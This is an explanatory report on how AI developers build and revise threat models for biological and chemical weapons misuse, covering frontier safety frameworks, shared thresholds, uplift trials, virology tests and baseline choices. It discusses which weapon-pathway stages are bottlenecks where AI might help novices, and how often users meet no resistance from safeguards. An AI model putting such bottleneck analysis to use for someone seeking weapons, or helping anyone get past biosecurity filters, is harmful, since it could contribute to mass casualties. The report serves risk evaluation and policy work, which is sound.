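# Stability and revision in threat models for catastrophic biological and chemical misuse of AI

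## What a threat model contains and who relies on it

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for how much they could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The tests start from a threat model, which is a written account of who could cause a given harm, by what route, and what an AI model could add. Developers set out their threat models, in varying detail, in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. The first were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and a draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from late 2023, and about a dozen companies now have one. People base tests, safeguards and long research projects on these threat models and need them to stay stable, but models improve, free tools spread, and governments change their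 behaviour.

Threat modelling comes from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, describes two ways of doing it in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts can begin with a catastrophe and ask how an AI model might help bring it about, or begin with what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. Good threat modelling usually combines the two. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls much the same exercise "risk modelling". Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes the two terms because a threat model implies someone who means harm, and some AI risks involve no such person. Weapons misuse always involves someone who means harm,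 so the older term, "threat model", fits it.

### The parts, in order

A threat model first specifies the harm, and published figures for it vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. Chin's example of a catastrophe is several million deaths. Far more people could manage an attack on the smallest of these scales than on the largest, so the figure chosen strongly affects which actors and weapons belong in the rest of the model.

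The actor is a person or group with a stated level of skill, and often a stated amount of money and time. A novice has basic technical training, and an expert has advanced training in the relevant science, which Microsoft defines as a doctorate. Anthropic also gave its novice funding and up to a year, in the 2025 wording reproduced in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). Chin's historical case is the 2001 mail attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to use it, so that person would count as an expert under today's labels. Much of the worry about AI concerns the far larger number of people without such training.

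Developers usually pair an actor with a kind of weapon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the two standard pairs: non-experts who use AI to make existing weapons, and experts who use it to make new ones. Anthropic calls its thresholds for them CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (novel weapons). According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a known weapon with catastrophic potential and deploy it.

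The pathway is the sequence of broad stages from intention to harm that the actor would have to complete. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes a GPT-4 study in which OpenAI divided the pathway into five stages, from the first idea to release. A bottleneck is a stage at which most attempts would fail without help, and how much a given kind of AI assistance raises the chance of success depends on where the bottleneck is. In an invented example, a novice has a 20% chance of getting through planning and then a 1% chance of getting through production, so the chance of completing both is 0.2%. A model that raised the planning chance to 80% would bring the total to 0.8%, while one that instead raised the production chance to 10% would bring it to 2%.

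CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank, starts with what each actor already has (money, training, equipment) and asks which of the missing pieces a model supplies. It cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no significant effect of AI on completing a series of practical stages. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are no longer the strongest, and its result does not rule out an effect. Still, testing only protocol writing would have given a very different picture of how much AI helps.

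Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing the harmful task when they have the AI model, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is the set of tools and information the person is assumed to have without the model, as of either a fixed year or today. An uplift figure means little without it. For example, multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 raises a 10% success rate to about 34%, but a 50% success rate to about 82%.

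The threshold is the level of capability or uplift at which a developer says stronger safeguards are required. Anthropic describes the principle as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain capability in biology, stricter protections follow. The Forum distinguishes between a threshold at which a model could enable extreme harm if released without further protection and a later one that is used to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release or further training.

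Tests show whether a model has crossed the first line, and each kind suits a different part of the pathway. The Forum recommends benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) and sample laboratory tasks to test a model's knowledge and its ability to do research on its own. It prefers having specialists probe the model to find out whether it can produce or judge ideas for a weapon. To measure how much a model helps non-experts, it prefers uplift studies, which compare people with and without the model. Safeguards limit misuse through filters on requests and answers, vetting of users, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft.

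### One example, from harm to safeguard

Suppose a threat model covers a novice trying to make a known weapon, left unspecified here. The harm is an attack that could kill thousands, and the actor has a science degree, some savings and a year. Analysts lay out the stages and conclude that most such people would fail in production, where written instructions leave out what practitioners know from experience. The baseline is a search engine and the published literature, and the threshold is significant help in getting past the production stage. An uplift study can test for this by having novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model. If the model helps a lot, the developer trains filters to catch requests for that sort of practical troubleshooting and watches for accounts that keep making them.

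Each choice rests on the ones before it, so the cost of a change depends on where it falls.

| What changes | What must be redone |
|---|---|
| The harm falls from thousands of deaths to a hundred | Nearly everything: more weapons and more actors come into scope |
| The actor becomes an expert | Bottlenecks, tests and safeguards: a trial with novices no longer answers the question, and an expert may pass user vetting with genuine credentials |
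| The model can operate specialised software by itself | The pathway, then the tests: a study of written advice misses work that the model does directly |
| Free tools improve | The uplift measurement, if the baseline moves with them; harm and actor stay as they were |
| "Significant" help becomes "reliable" help | The reading of old results, and perhaps some new trials |
| Someone gets past a filter | The filter and the tests of the filter |

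The third row is already a concern. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents and biological tools together may have capabilities that tests of either alone do not show. A problem found in a lower row can also require a change to a higher one. If people who keep getting past a filter turn out to be better trained than the threat model assumed, its description of the actor was wrong, and a new filter will not correct that.

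### The threshold that companies share

In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum compared the frameworks of the six members that had published thresholds (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and found slight variations on a single core threshold for biology. A model crosses this threshold when it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. This was the only threshold on which the members fully agreed, though several also had thresholds for help to experts. The Forum's own list, *Publications*, has no later brief on biosafety thresholds.

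The agreement is looser than it looks. Amazon asked whether a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, and Meta whether small groups could carry out complex laboratory work consistently. OpenAI asked for "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. A model that gives excellent advice which novices then carry out badly might meet OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's. All six also rely on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that each developer has to judge what the word covers. In the invented example above, a model raised the chance of success from 0.2% to 0.8%. That is a fourfold increase but a gain of only 0.6 percentage points, and the published wording does not settle which measure decides whether the increase is significant.

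The shared threshold is one of four types that the Forum describes.

| Type | What it fixes | How measurable | How close to the risk itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The processing power used in training | Easy, even before any test | Distant: more computing power does not always bring more danger |
| Capability threshold | A specific ability that matters in a weapons scenario | Fairly easy | Closer than computing power, but still indirect |
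| Outcome-based threshold | A scenario, such as a non-expert making a weapon with AI help | Hard: realistic scenarios are difficult to define and test | Tied directly to a real harm |
| Risk threshold | A maximum likelihood and severity of harm, in numbers | Hardest: the estimates are very uncertain | The risk itself |

Thresholds closer to the actual risk are usually harder to measure, and the Forum regards capability thresholds, the most common type, as a reasonable compromise. But whoever sets a capability threshold has already made some guess about how that capability would lead to deaths, and the guess is in the threat model, which outsiders may never see. A risk threshold would make the guess explicit, but it would require numbers that nobody has, such as how many people would attempt an attack. Because information alone may not overcome the need for a laboratory and dangerous materials,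 the Forum advises companies to treat crossing the shared threshold mainly as a reason for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

### Biological and chemical threats under one heading

All this was worked out mainly for biology. Chemical weapons differ in at least two ways that matter for a threat model.

One difference between biological and chemical weapons is how they spread. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that engineered pathogens can replicate and travel around the world, whereas the effects of conventional weapons stay local. Chemical agents do not replicate either, so the harm they can do depends on how much the actor makes and delivers. For a disease that spreads, the starting amount matters much less, and one success could be enough. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, adds in its essay *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biological risks favour the attacker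 and that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than the hacking ability of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. A low probability of success therefore matters more for biological weapons, and a threshold that suits one kind of weapon may be too strict or too lax for the other.

The other difference is control of materials. In one demonstration, researchers used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 potentially toxic ones within six hours. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* points out that making such compounds takes expertise, specialised equipment and controlled ingredients, which puts it far beyond most non-state actors. On the biological side, much depends on whether suppliers of synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. The US government issued a screening framework in 2023, and CSIS reported in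 2026 that the update was about a year overdue. A threat model that relies on such a barrier has to be revisited if the barrier weakens, regardless of any change in AI.

Companies nonetheless tend to put biological and chemical misuse under one heading, usually CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The Forum's reason is that both involve the same feared scenario, in which AI gives people with few resources an ability that only a few well-resourced actors used to have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats the two together and notes substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall risk of either. Grouping them is also practical, because the same actor categories and much of the same filtering can serve for both.

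The drawback is that the chemical part of the threat model is often adapted from the biological part. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a scheme written for biological threats to chemical ones by analogy. It includes the risk that people could use chemical knowledge for harm without extensive laboratory infrastructure, which fits poorly with the emphasis on equipment and controlled ingredients just described. The two may concern different harms, such as a small poisoning and a mass-casualty weapon. A separate chemical threat model would have to specify which of these harms it covers.

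### How much companies publish

Stelling and colleagues, at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria derived from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. On risk modelling, the criterion closest to this report's subject, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the other ten between 4% and 29%. All twelve fell short of 50%, which on the study's scale means a moderate treatment with important gaps. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways, and the researchers considered xAI's five-step account of a weapons pathway the best example they found.

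No company published a probability or severity score for its risk models, and none made a substantive commitment to update those models with what its expert testers find. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on tracking risk outside their own systems, such as the growing skill of attackers or the falling cost of drawing dangerous abilities out of an AI model. A company that does not track these changes will have trouble noticing when its threat model is out of date.

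The authors graded only published documents, and a company may do much more in private, or less than it promises. They call their own benchmark aspirational, and scoring of this kind involves judgment. They assessed Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, before its rewrite in 2026. Companies also have a legitimate reason to withhold technical steps, since publishing a detailed pathway to a weapon could help someone build one. But that hardly explains why they don't state how many deaths they have in mind and at what probability, or which outside developments they watch.

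### Who relies on it, and for how long

Test designers use threat models most directly. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that all the leading AI laboratories cite its tests in the documents accompanying major releases, but concedes that nobody yet knows how scores translate into real-world risk. A test takes time to design and check, and is most useful if it can be run on several generations of models. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts complain testing already lags behind the models. For example, when CSIS drew on the laboratory trial with 153 participants in the summer of 2026, the models in the trial were about a year old. Test designers therefore need the actor, the task and the baseline in a threat model to stay the same for at least a year or so.

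Engineers who build safeguards work on a much shorter timescale. When somebody finds a way past a filter, the engineers may have to respond within days. They usually can, because a new filter doesn't change the harm or the actor described in the threat model. They need the threat model to give a stable account of which help to block, since a filter that is too broad also turns away students and medical researchers.

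Outside researchers at universities and institutes may need a threat model to stay stable the longest, because they have to win funding, recruit participants and publish. Their findings are also more useful when others can compare them with results from years before.

Regulators need a definite text that was in force on a given day. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice must supply theirs to the EU's AI Office. A regulator can work with revisions as long as each has a date and a clear meaning, but a threshold that uses the word "significant" without defining it is hard to enforce in any version.

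All of these people rely on the same document. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 took effect, and 8 July, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) did. In the May version, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The change may well have been an improvement, but a research group halfway through a study based on the earlier wording would have ended up with results about a threshold the company no longer used.

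## Why research needs a threat model that stays fixed

A change like Anthropic's disrupts a research group's long studies more than its short ones, and studies of uplift take months. Changes to a threat model also make it harder to compare studies and to tell whether a safeguard has improved.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

The 153-participant trial that CSIS cited, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is the largest public one of its kind. It used stand-in tasks to test whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience do the hands-on work of producing a virus. Participants had at most two weeks of practice in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

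An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to work with the internet only, and 77 to work with the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, they worked alone in an equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals but no protocols, and did not tell them which materials to use. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

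The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling genetic material and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates (AI to internet only) runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

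Far fewer people finished than expected. The team had sized the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

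Most of the other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary by the organisation that ran the trial, reports 16 of 17 steps, with a similar overall result.) A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that success at a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI. Its 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and even a small disadvantage. The researchers added this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered comparison.

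The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders, and its members include the companies whose models the participants used. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

### How old the result was when it appeared

The available models changed even during the trial. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August, with about two weeks left, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the last week. By then they had done most of their work. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, about six months after the last session and nearly eight months after the first.

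Participants in the trial used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. By February 2026, Google DeepMind had released Gemini 3 Pro and then Gemini 3.1 Pro. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, cites both newer models and an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's filters. If the estimate also holds for biology, which is uncertain, models about as good as those in the trial were freely available before the results came out.

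Six months is a reasonable time for a trial of this size, because the researchers had to check the samples, analyse the data and consult biosecurity advisers on whether to publish. A faster team might have finished a month or two sooner, but it would still have reported on models that their developers had already replaced.

The trial's length also limits how well it can test a company's threshold. Anthropic's 2025 wording allowed the novice up to a year, while the trial's participants had eight weeks, or at most 156 hours. A participant who was progressing faster with AI but ran out of time counts as a failure in the trial but might count as a success under the threshold. The researchers could have designed a longer trial only if they had expected the definition of the novice to stay the same until the trial ended.

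### Knowledge, advice and laboratory work

Results on written tests look very different. Specialists wrote and reviewed the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. Participants in the laboratory trial had access to o3.

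In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied novices working at a computer, a setting between the written test and the laboratory. The novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with AI or with only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. The overall odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

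These are the scores on the virology test. The last row comes from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers only the 107 questions that need no images.

| Who answered | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | Up to 90 minutes per task |
| Experts with the internet | 22.2% | 15 to 30 minutes per question |
| Novices with AI and the internet | 27.7% | Up to 90 minutes per task |
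| The Beam model alone | 52% | Text-only questions, on which experts scored 21.1% |

The comparison between novices and experts is less impressive than it looks, because the novices had at least three times as long. There were also only ten novices, with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, and they alternated between working with AI and without it. The gap between 5.1% and 27.7% is much more convincing, because the same people worked under the same time limit in both conditions.

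Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, models scored 49.2%, experts 32.5% and novices with AI 25.3%. So the novices did not benefit from much of what the models could do. Some ignored correct advice, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

For an AI model to contribute to an attack by a novice, the model must have the relevant knowledge, and the novice must be able to extract it, recognise which answers are right, and then do the physical work. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the model's knowledge, Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could extract it, and Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could use it in a laboratory. A large effect at one step is consistent with a small or uncertain effect at the next.

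In the laboratory trial, participants got usable step-by-step instructions from the models for growing cells, but in the genetic assembly task the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone handle cells may convey things that a written answer doesn't, though the trial did not test this directly. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

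The two studies' results are also closer than their headline findings suggest. On the longest task in the computer-based study, a virology design exercise in several parts, novices with AI scored 53.4% and novices without it scored 58.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. All the novices had received the key scientific paper, so the exercise tested reading more than searching, and AI added little. Neither study examined the remaining links. The laboratory trial supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

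Combining these findings requires a threat model that lists the stages and keeps them the same from one study to the next. If a company divided its pathway into different stages for the second study, nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the models, the people or the new stages.

### Comparing one study with another

Researchers do not share a definition of uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several. RAND, a research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to harmful real-world tasks and bad actors. Anthropic also uses the term mainly for weapons risks, but gives no methodological definition. A study can therefore find uplift by RAND's definition that has no bearing on Anthropic's threshold.

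The term "expert" is just as loosely defined. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks that AI agents carry out largely by writing code, compares models with people who have a doctorate in biology and at least two years of programming experience. Its developers say there is no consensus on who counts as an expert, and that different groups would score differently. An excellent virologist with no programming experience might do badly on it. If a later study used such people as its experts, models could beat them by a wider margin than before without having improved.

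A small change in the questions can have a similar effect. Experts scored similarly in the comparison that Zhang and colleagues used (22.2%) and on the text-only subset (21.1%). But 172 of the 279 questions need images, so a model that is weak at reading images could score quite differently on the two versions. The 52% in the table is therefore not comparable with scores from the full test unless someone has run both versions on the same models.

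### A target for safeguards

Engineers can say whether a safeguard works only if they know what it has to stop. Suppose a filter blocks 90 of 100 test requests in March and 95 of 100 in June. If the requests are the same, the filter has improved, but if the company changed its threat model in between and rewrote the requests to match, the June requests may be easier to catch.

Zhang and colleagues give a real example of the difficulty. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards do little to reduce dangerous use. The figure comes from participants' notes on their work, so it includes everyone who never mentioned safeguards. More importantly, many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory problems. A filter meant to stop people from making a known weapon should probably allow questions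 from the Virology Capabilities Test, because hospital virologists ask similar ones.

The judgment is less clear for another set in the study, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. A strict developer might want to block some of those answers, at least for users it has not vetted. Without a written statement of what help the filters were supposed to withhold, readers can't tell whether the 89.6% reflects a serious failure or a filter working as intended.

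The laboratory trial avoided this problem by using models without filters. Its results concern what the models could do for a novice and do not show how well safeguards would have held up. A developer that wants to know both has to run both kinds of test against the same threat model. Common methods for testing safeguards are recent. *BioTIER* cites a report towards a shared standard for testing biological safeguards, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in June 2026.

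### Nine problems with uplift studies

A stable threat model would not by itself make uplift studies reliable. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies, in fields from biosecurity to education. They sorted the difficulties into nine groups, which the table lists with examples, mostly from the two studies above.

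| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | A team tests one route and learns nothing about the others | The laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory |
| Comparison group | "Without AI" can mean a search engine, specialist software or human experts | Both studies allowed the internet and barred AI tools |
| Recruitment | Volunteers stand in for attackers, whose motives differ | The laboratory trial paid people from the Boston area by the hour |
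| Skill with AI | People new to AI may gain little now and far more after six months of practice | A four-hour course was the only training in the laboratory trial |
| Changing models | Developers alter a model during a study, sometimes without notice | Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the computer-based study |
| Leaks between groups | Participants share tips, or the comparison group uses AI anyway | Four of the 76 internet-only participants in the laboratory trial admitted occasional use |
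| Expectations | People know whether they have AI, and this may affect how they work | Neither study could hide it from participants |
| Poor documentation | Readers cannot tell what participants did | One interviewee could not tell from developers' reports whether people had a day or a week |
| Reading across models and time | A result covers one model, one group and one task at one moment | Testing another model means recruiting new people |

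Most of these problems are familiar from medicine and economics. Paskov and colleagues rate only one, the changing model, as specific to AI. A drug's composition does not change during a trial, but one interviewee noticed that the "exact same model" had begun to refuse more requests after an update. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups may still be valid, though the study then measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches only some of them, the comparison is in doubt.

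Developers could fairly easily solve the problem of models changing during a study by guaranteeing researchers access to an unchanged copy until the study ends. Interviewees also proposed shared libraries of tasks, agreed conventions for the comparison group, and reports with different levels of detail for readers with different clearance. Shared tasks and conventions require many teams to accept the same description of the actor and the pathway, so they would be hard to maintain if each company revised its description on its own schedule.

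Speed and rigour also conflict. Careful studies of long tasks can take months or years, and by the end the research question may have changed along with the model. Some researchers would give up part of the rigour. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the report of an earlier pilot, argues that statistical tests make little sense for uplift studies and that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. This would suit a small, quick study, and the low completion rates in the larger trial show how easily a result can fall short of statistical significance. But detailed descriptions are much harder to compare than success rates. The count of steps completed in the laboratory trial may be a good compromise, since it gives a number and still shows where people got stuck.

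One interviewee noted that a study can examine how well people use today's AI for a task, or how well they would use the same model a few years after its release, once they have had more practice. A company deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know about that later use, while a trial with beginners measures today's skill. The threat model should specify which is meant, but according to Paskov and colleagues, the threat models behind misuse studies are often under-specified.

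The paper's evidence also has limits. Sixteen of the 53 people approached gave interviews, and only one of the 16 worked at an AI company. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so this advice on fast-moving research was nine months old when the revised paper appeared in May 2026.

### When a fixed test stops being useful

The obvious objection to a fixed threat model is that the danger can change. A test built on the model may then keep producing numbers that no longer help anyone make decisions.

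This can happen through saturation, which normally means that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish good models from better ones. By that standard the Virology Capabilities Test is not yet saturated, with a score of 52% on its text-only questions. But developers also use such tests to check whether a model outperforms experts, and the test is of little further use for that purpose because o3 had already outscored most experts in early 2025. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, all 13 models in *Beam Model Technical Report* beat the expert reference, so a fourteenth probably will too.

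Harder questions would help rank the models again, but they would not show whether a higher-scoring model gives a novice more practical help, which is what the shared threshold concerns. The novices in the computer-based study already got less out of the models than the models could give.

Test questions can also leak. In the computer-based study, a few participants found questions from two public tests posted in full online, and the researchers ended data collection early for one of the tests. Questions that are available online can also end up in the text that companies use to train their models, and a model that has seen the answers will score better without being any more capable. Keeping the questions secret reduces this risk, but then outsiders cannot check them. Even with secret questions, a developer that trains a model on many similar problems may raise its score faster than its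 general usefulness in a laboratory. The longer a test remains in use, the more opportunities arise for both leaks and this kind of training.

The hardest case is a test that still works but measures something that no longer matters. The laboratory trial measured what novices gained from conversations with general-purpose models. Hong and colleagues point out that specialised biology systems have since reduced errors in analysing genetic sequences, which were one obstacle for their participants. They also warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case or of what people could do with automated laboratory tools. A company could repeat the trial every year and get reassuring results about chat advice while the more serious risk came from elsewhere.

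Settling on a threat model early can also preserve its mistakes. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable models, and say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature. They add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. If they are right, some current scenarios are probably wrong, and researchers who kept using them to make results comparable would get consistent results about the wrong threats.

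These are good reasons to replace tests and correct scenarios, but weaker reasons to change a scenario mid-study, because a dated result can still be informative if readers know exactly what question it answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they learned the results of the laboratory trial and saw one another's predictions. Some of that narrowing may have come from seeing what the others thought. Still, the forecasters could also say what a future result would mean to them. If a repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift, they would associate that with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

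That forecast assumes that the trial is repeated with newer models but the same tasks, the same kind of participants and the same rules for success. The results could then be compared with the earlier figures, and the designers would know to plan for completion rates near 6% instead of 19%. A repeat would also be expensive. The 153 participants in the first trial averaged 37 sessions each and put in more than 22,000 hours in total. A trial with entirely new tasks would cost about as much but would not show how much the models had improved. Even an exact repeat could not completely isolate the effect of the newer models, because the new participants would have had another year or more of practice with AI.

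## Choosing the baseline against which uplift is measured

Anyone who repeated the laboratory trial would have to decide whether the comparison group, which was not supposed to use AI in 2025, may now use free open models. Allowing this would match the tools a real attacker has, but it would also make the model being tested seem to help less.

In percentage points, the formula for uplift is:

*Uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the baseline*

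Uplift compares the chance of completing a task with the developer's model to the baseline chance of completing the same task without it, for the same kind of person and the same time limit. If search engines, free software or other companies' models improve, the baseline chance can rise, and uplift then falls even though the developer's model has not changed.

In a hypothetical example, novices succeed at a task 5% of the time with 2021 tools, 12% with today's public tools and 15% with a new model. The developer's threshold is an uplift of 8 percentage points.

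| Baseline | Calculation | Uplift | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: the tools of 2021 | 15 − 5 | 10 points | Yes |
| Moving: today's public tools | 15 − 12 | 3 points | No |

The two results differ by 7 points because public tools have improved by that much since 2021. The model is equally capable in both rows. Choosing between two fixed baseline years can matter just as much. If the tools of 2023 gave a success rate of 8%, a developer using that year would find an uplift of 7 points and conclude that its model was just below the threshold.

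### What companies compare their models with

In May 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic used a fixed year as the baseline, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since kept the fixed years only in part. Google DeepMind's threshold required a "substantial increase" in an actor's ability and Microsoft's required a "meaningful uplift", but the wording the Forum reproduced gave no baseline for either.

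| Company | Baseline in May 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 | Same year in a second framework of May 2026; main framework under revision |
| Anthropic | Online resources of 2023 | No year for known weapons; AI models of 2023 for novel weapons |
| Amazon | Publicly available research and tools | Same wording when Amazon tested its Nova 2.0 Lite model |
| Meta | What is available now | New framework, with comparisons to similar models from Meta and others |

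In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so this baseline excludes modern chatbots. OpenAI also mentions 2021 in its rule for deciding which dangers to track. The rule requires a harm to be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools but without frontier AI. The Critical threshold, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel weapon, has no baseline, so a model that can do this crosses it regardless of what else is available.

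OpenAI used the 2021 wording again in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which it published on 28 May to show how it complies with laws in California and the EU. But the lowest of the framework's three risk tiers includes models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", without a year. If the web has improved enough since 2021, a model could fit both that description and the next tier's. The 2021 baseline may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

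The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no baseline year for its known-weapons threshold, so a reader can't tell whether "significantly help" means compared with a library or with a free AI model. This makes little practical difference for now, because Anthropic already applies the safeguards that go with the threshold. The threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's baseline excludes the chatbots of 2023, so OpenAI measures the effect of nearly all modern AI, while Anthropic measures only what AI has added since 2023.

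Amazon sets its threshold at uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools" and gives internet search as an example. It does not specify whether free AI models or Amazon's own earlier models count. If the earlier models count, every model Amazon releases makes it harder for the next one to cross the threshold.

Meta had an updated framework in place by April 2026, when it released its Muse Spark model (Fortune, 2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by how much a model would contribute to a threat scenario. Meta also compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, both its own and other companies'. This comparison shifts over time, but Meta uses it mainly to anticipate risks and put test results in context.

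A fixed baseline is also hard to reproduce in a trial, because nobody can give participants the internet of 2021. The control groups in the laboratory trial and the computer-based study could use the web but not AI, which is fairly close to OpenAI's baseline. However, the web has newer videos, and some participants had probably learned things from chatbots before the trial. Neither study shows how much the tested models added to the free AI tools available at the time, which a moving baseline requires.

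### How small steps add up

Suppose the developer in the invented example releases five models. Each adds 3 points to what public tools allow at the time, and public tools catch up before the next model comes out.

| Release | Success with public tools | Success with the new model | Uplift, moving baseline | Uplift, 2021 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 15% | 3 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 15% | 18% | 3 points | 13 points |
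| 3 | 18% | 21% | 3 points | 16 points |
| 4 | 21% | 24% | 3 points | 19 points |
| 5 | 24% | 27% | 3 points | 22 points |

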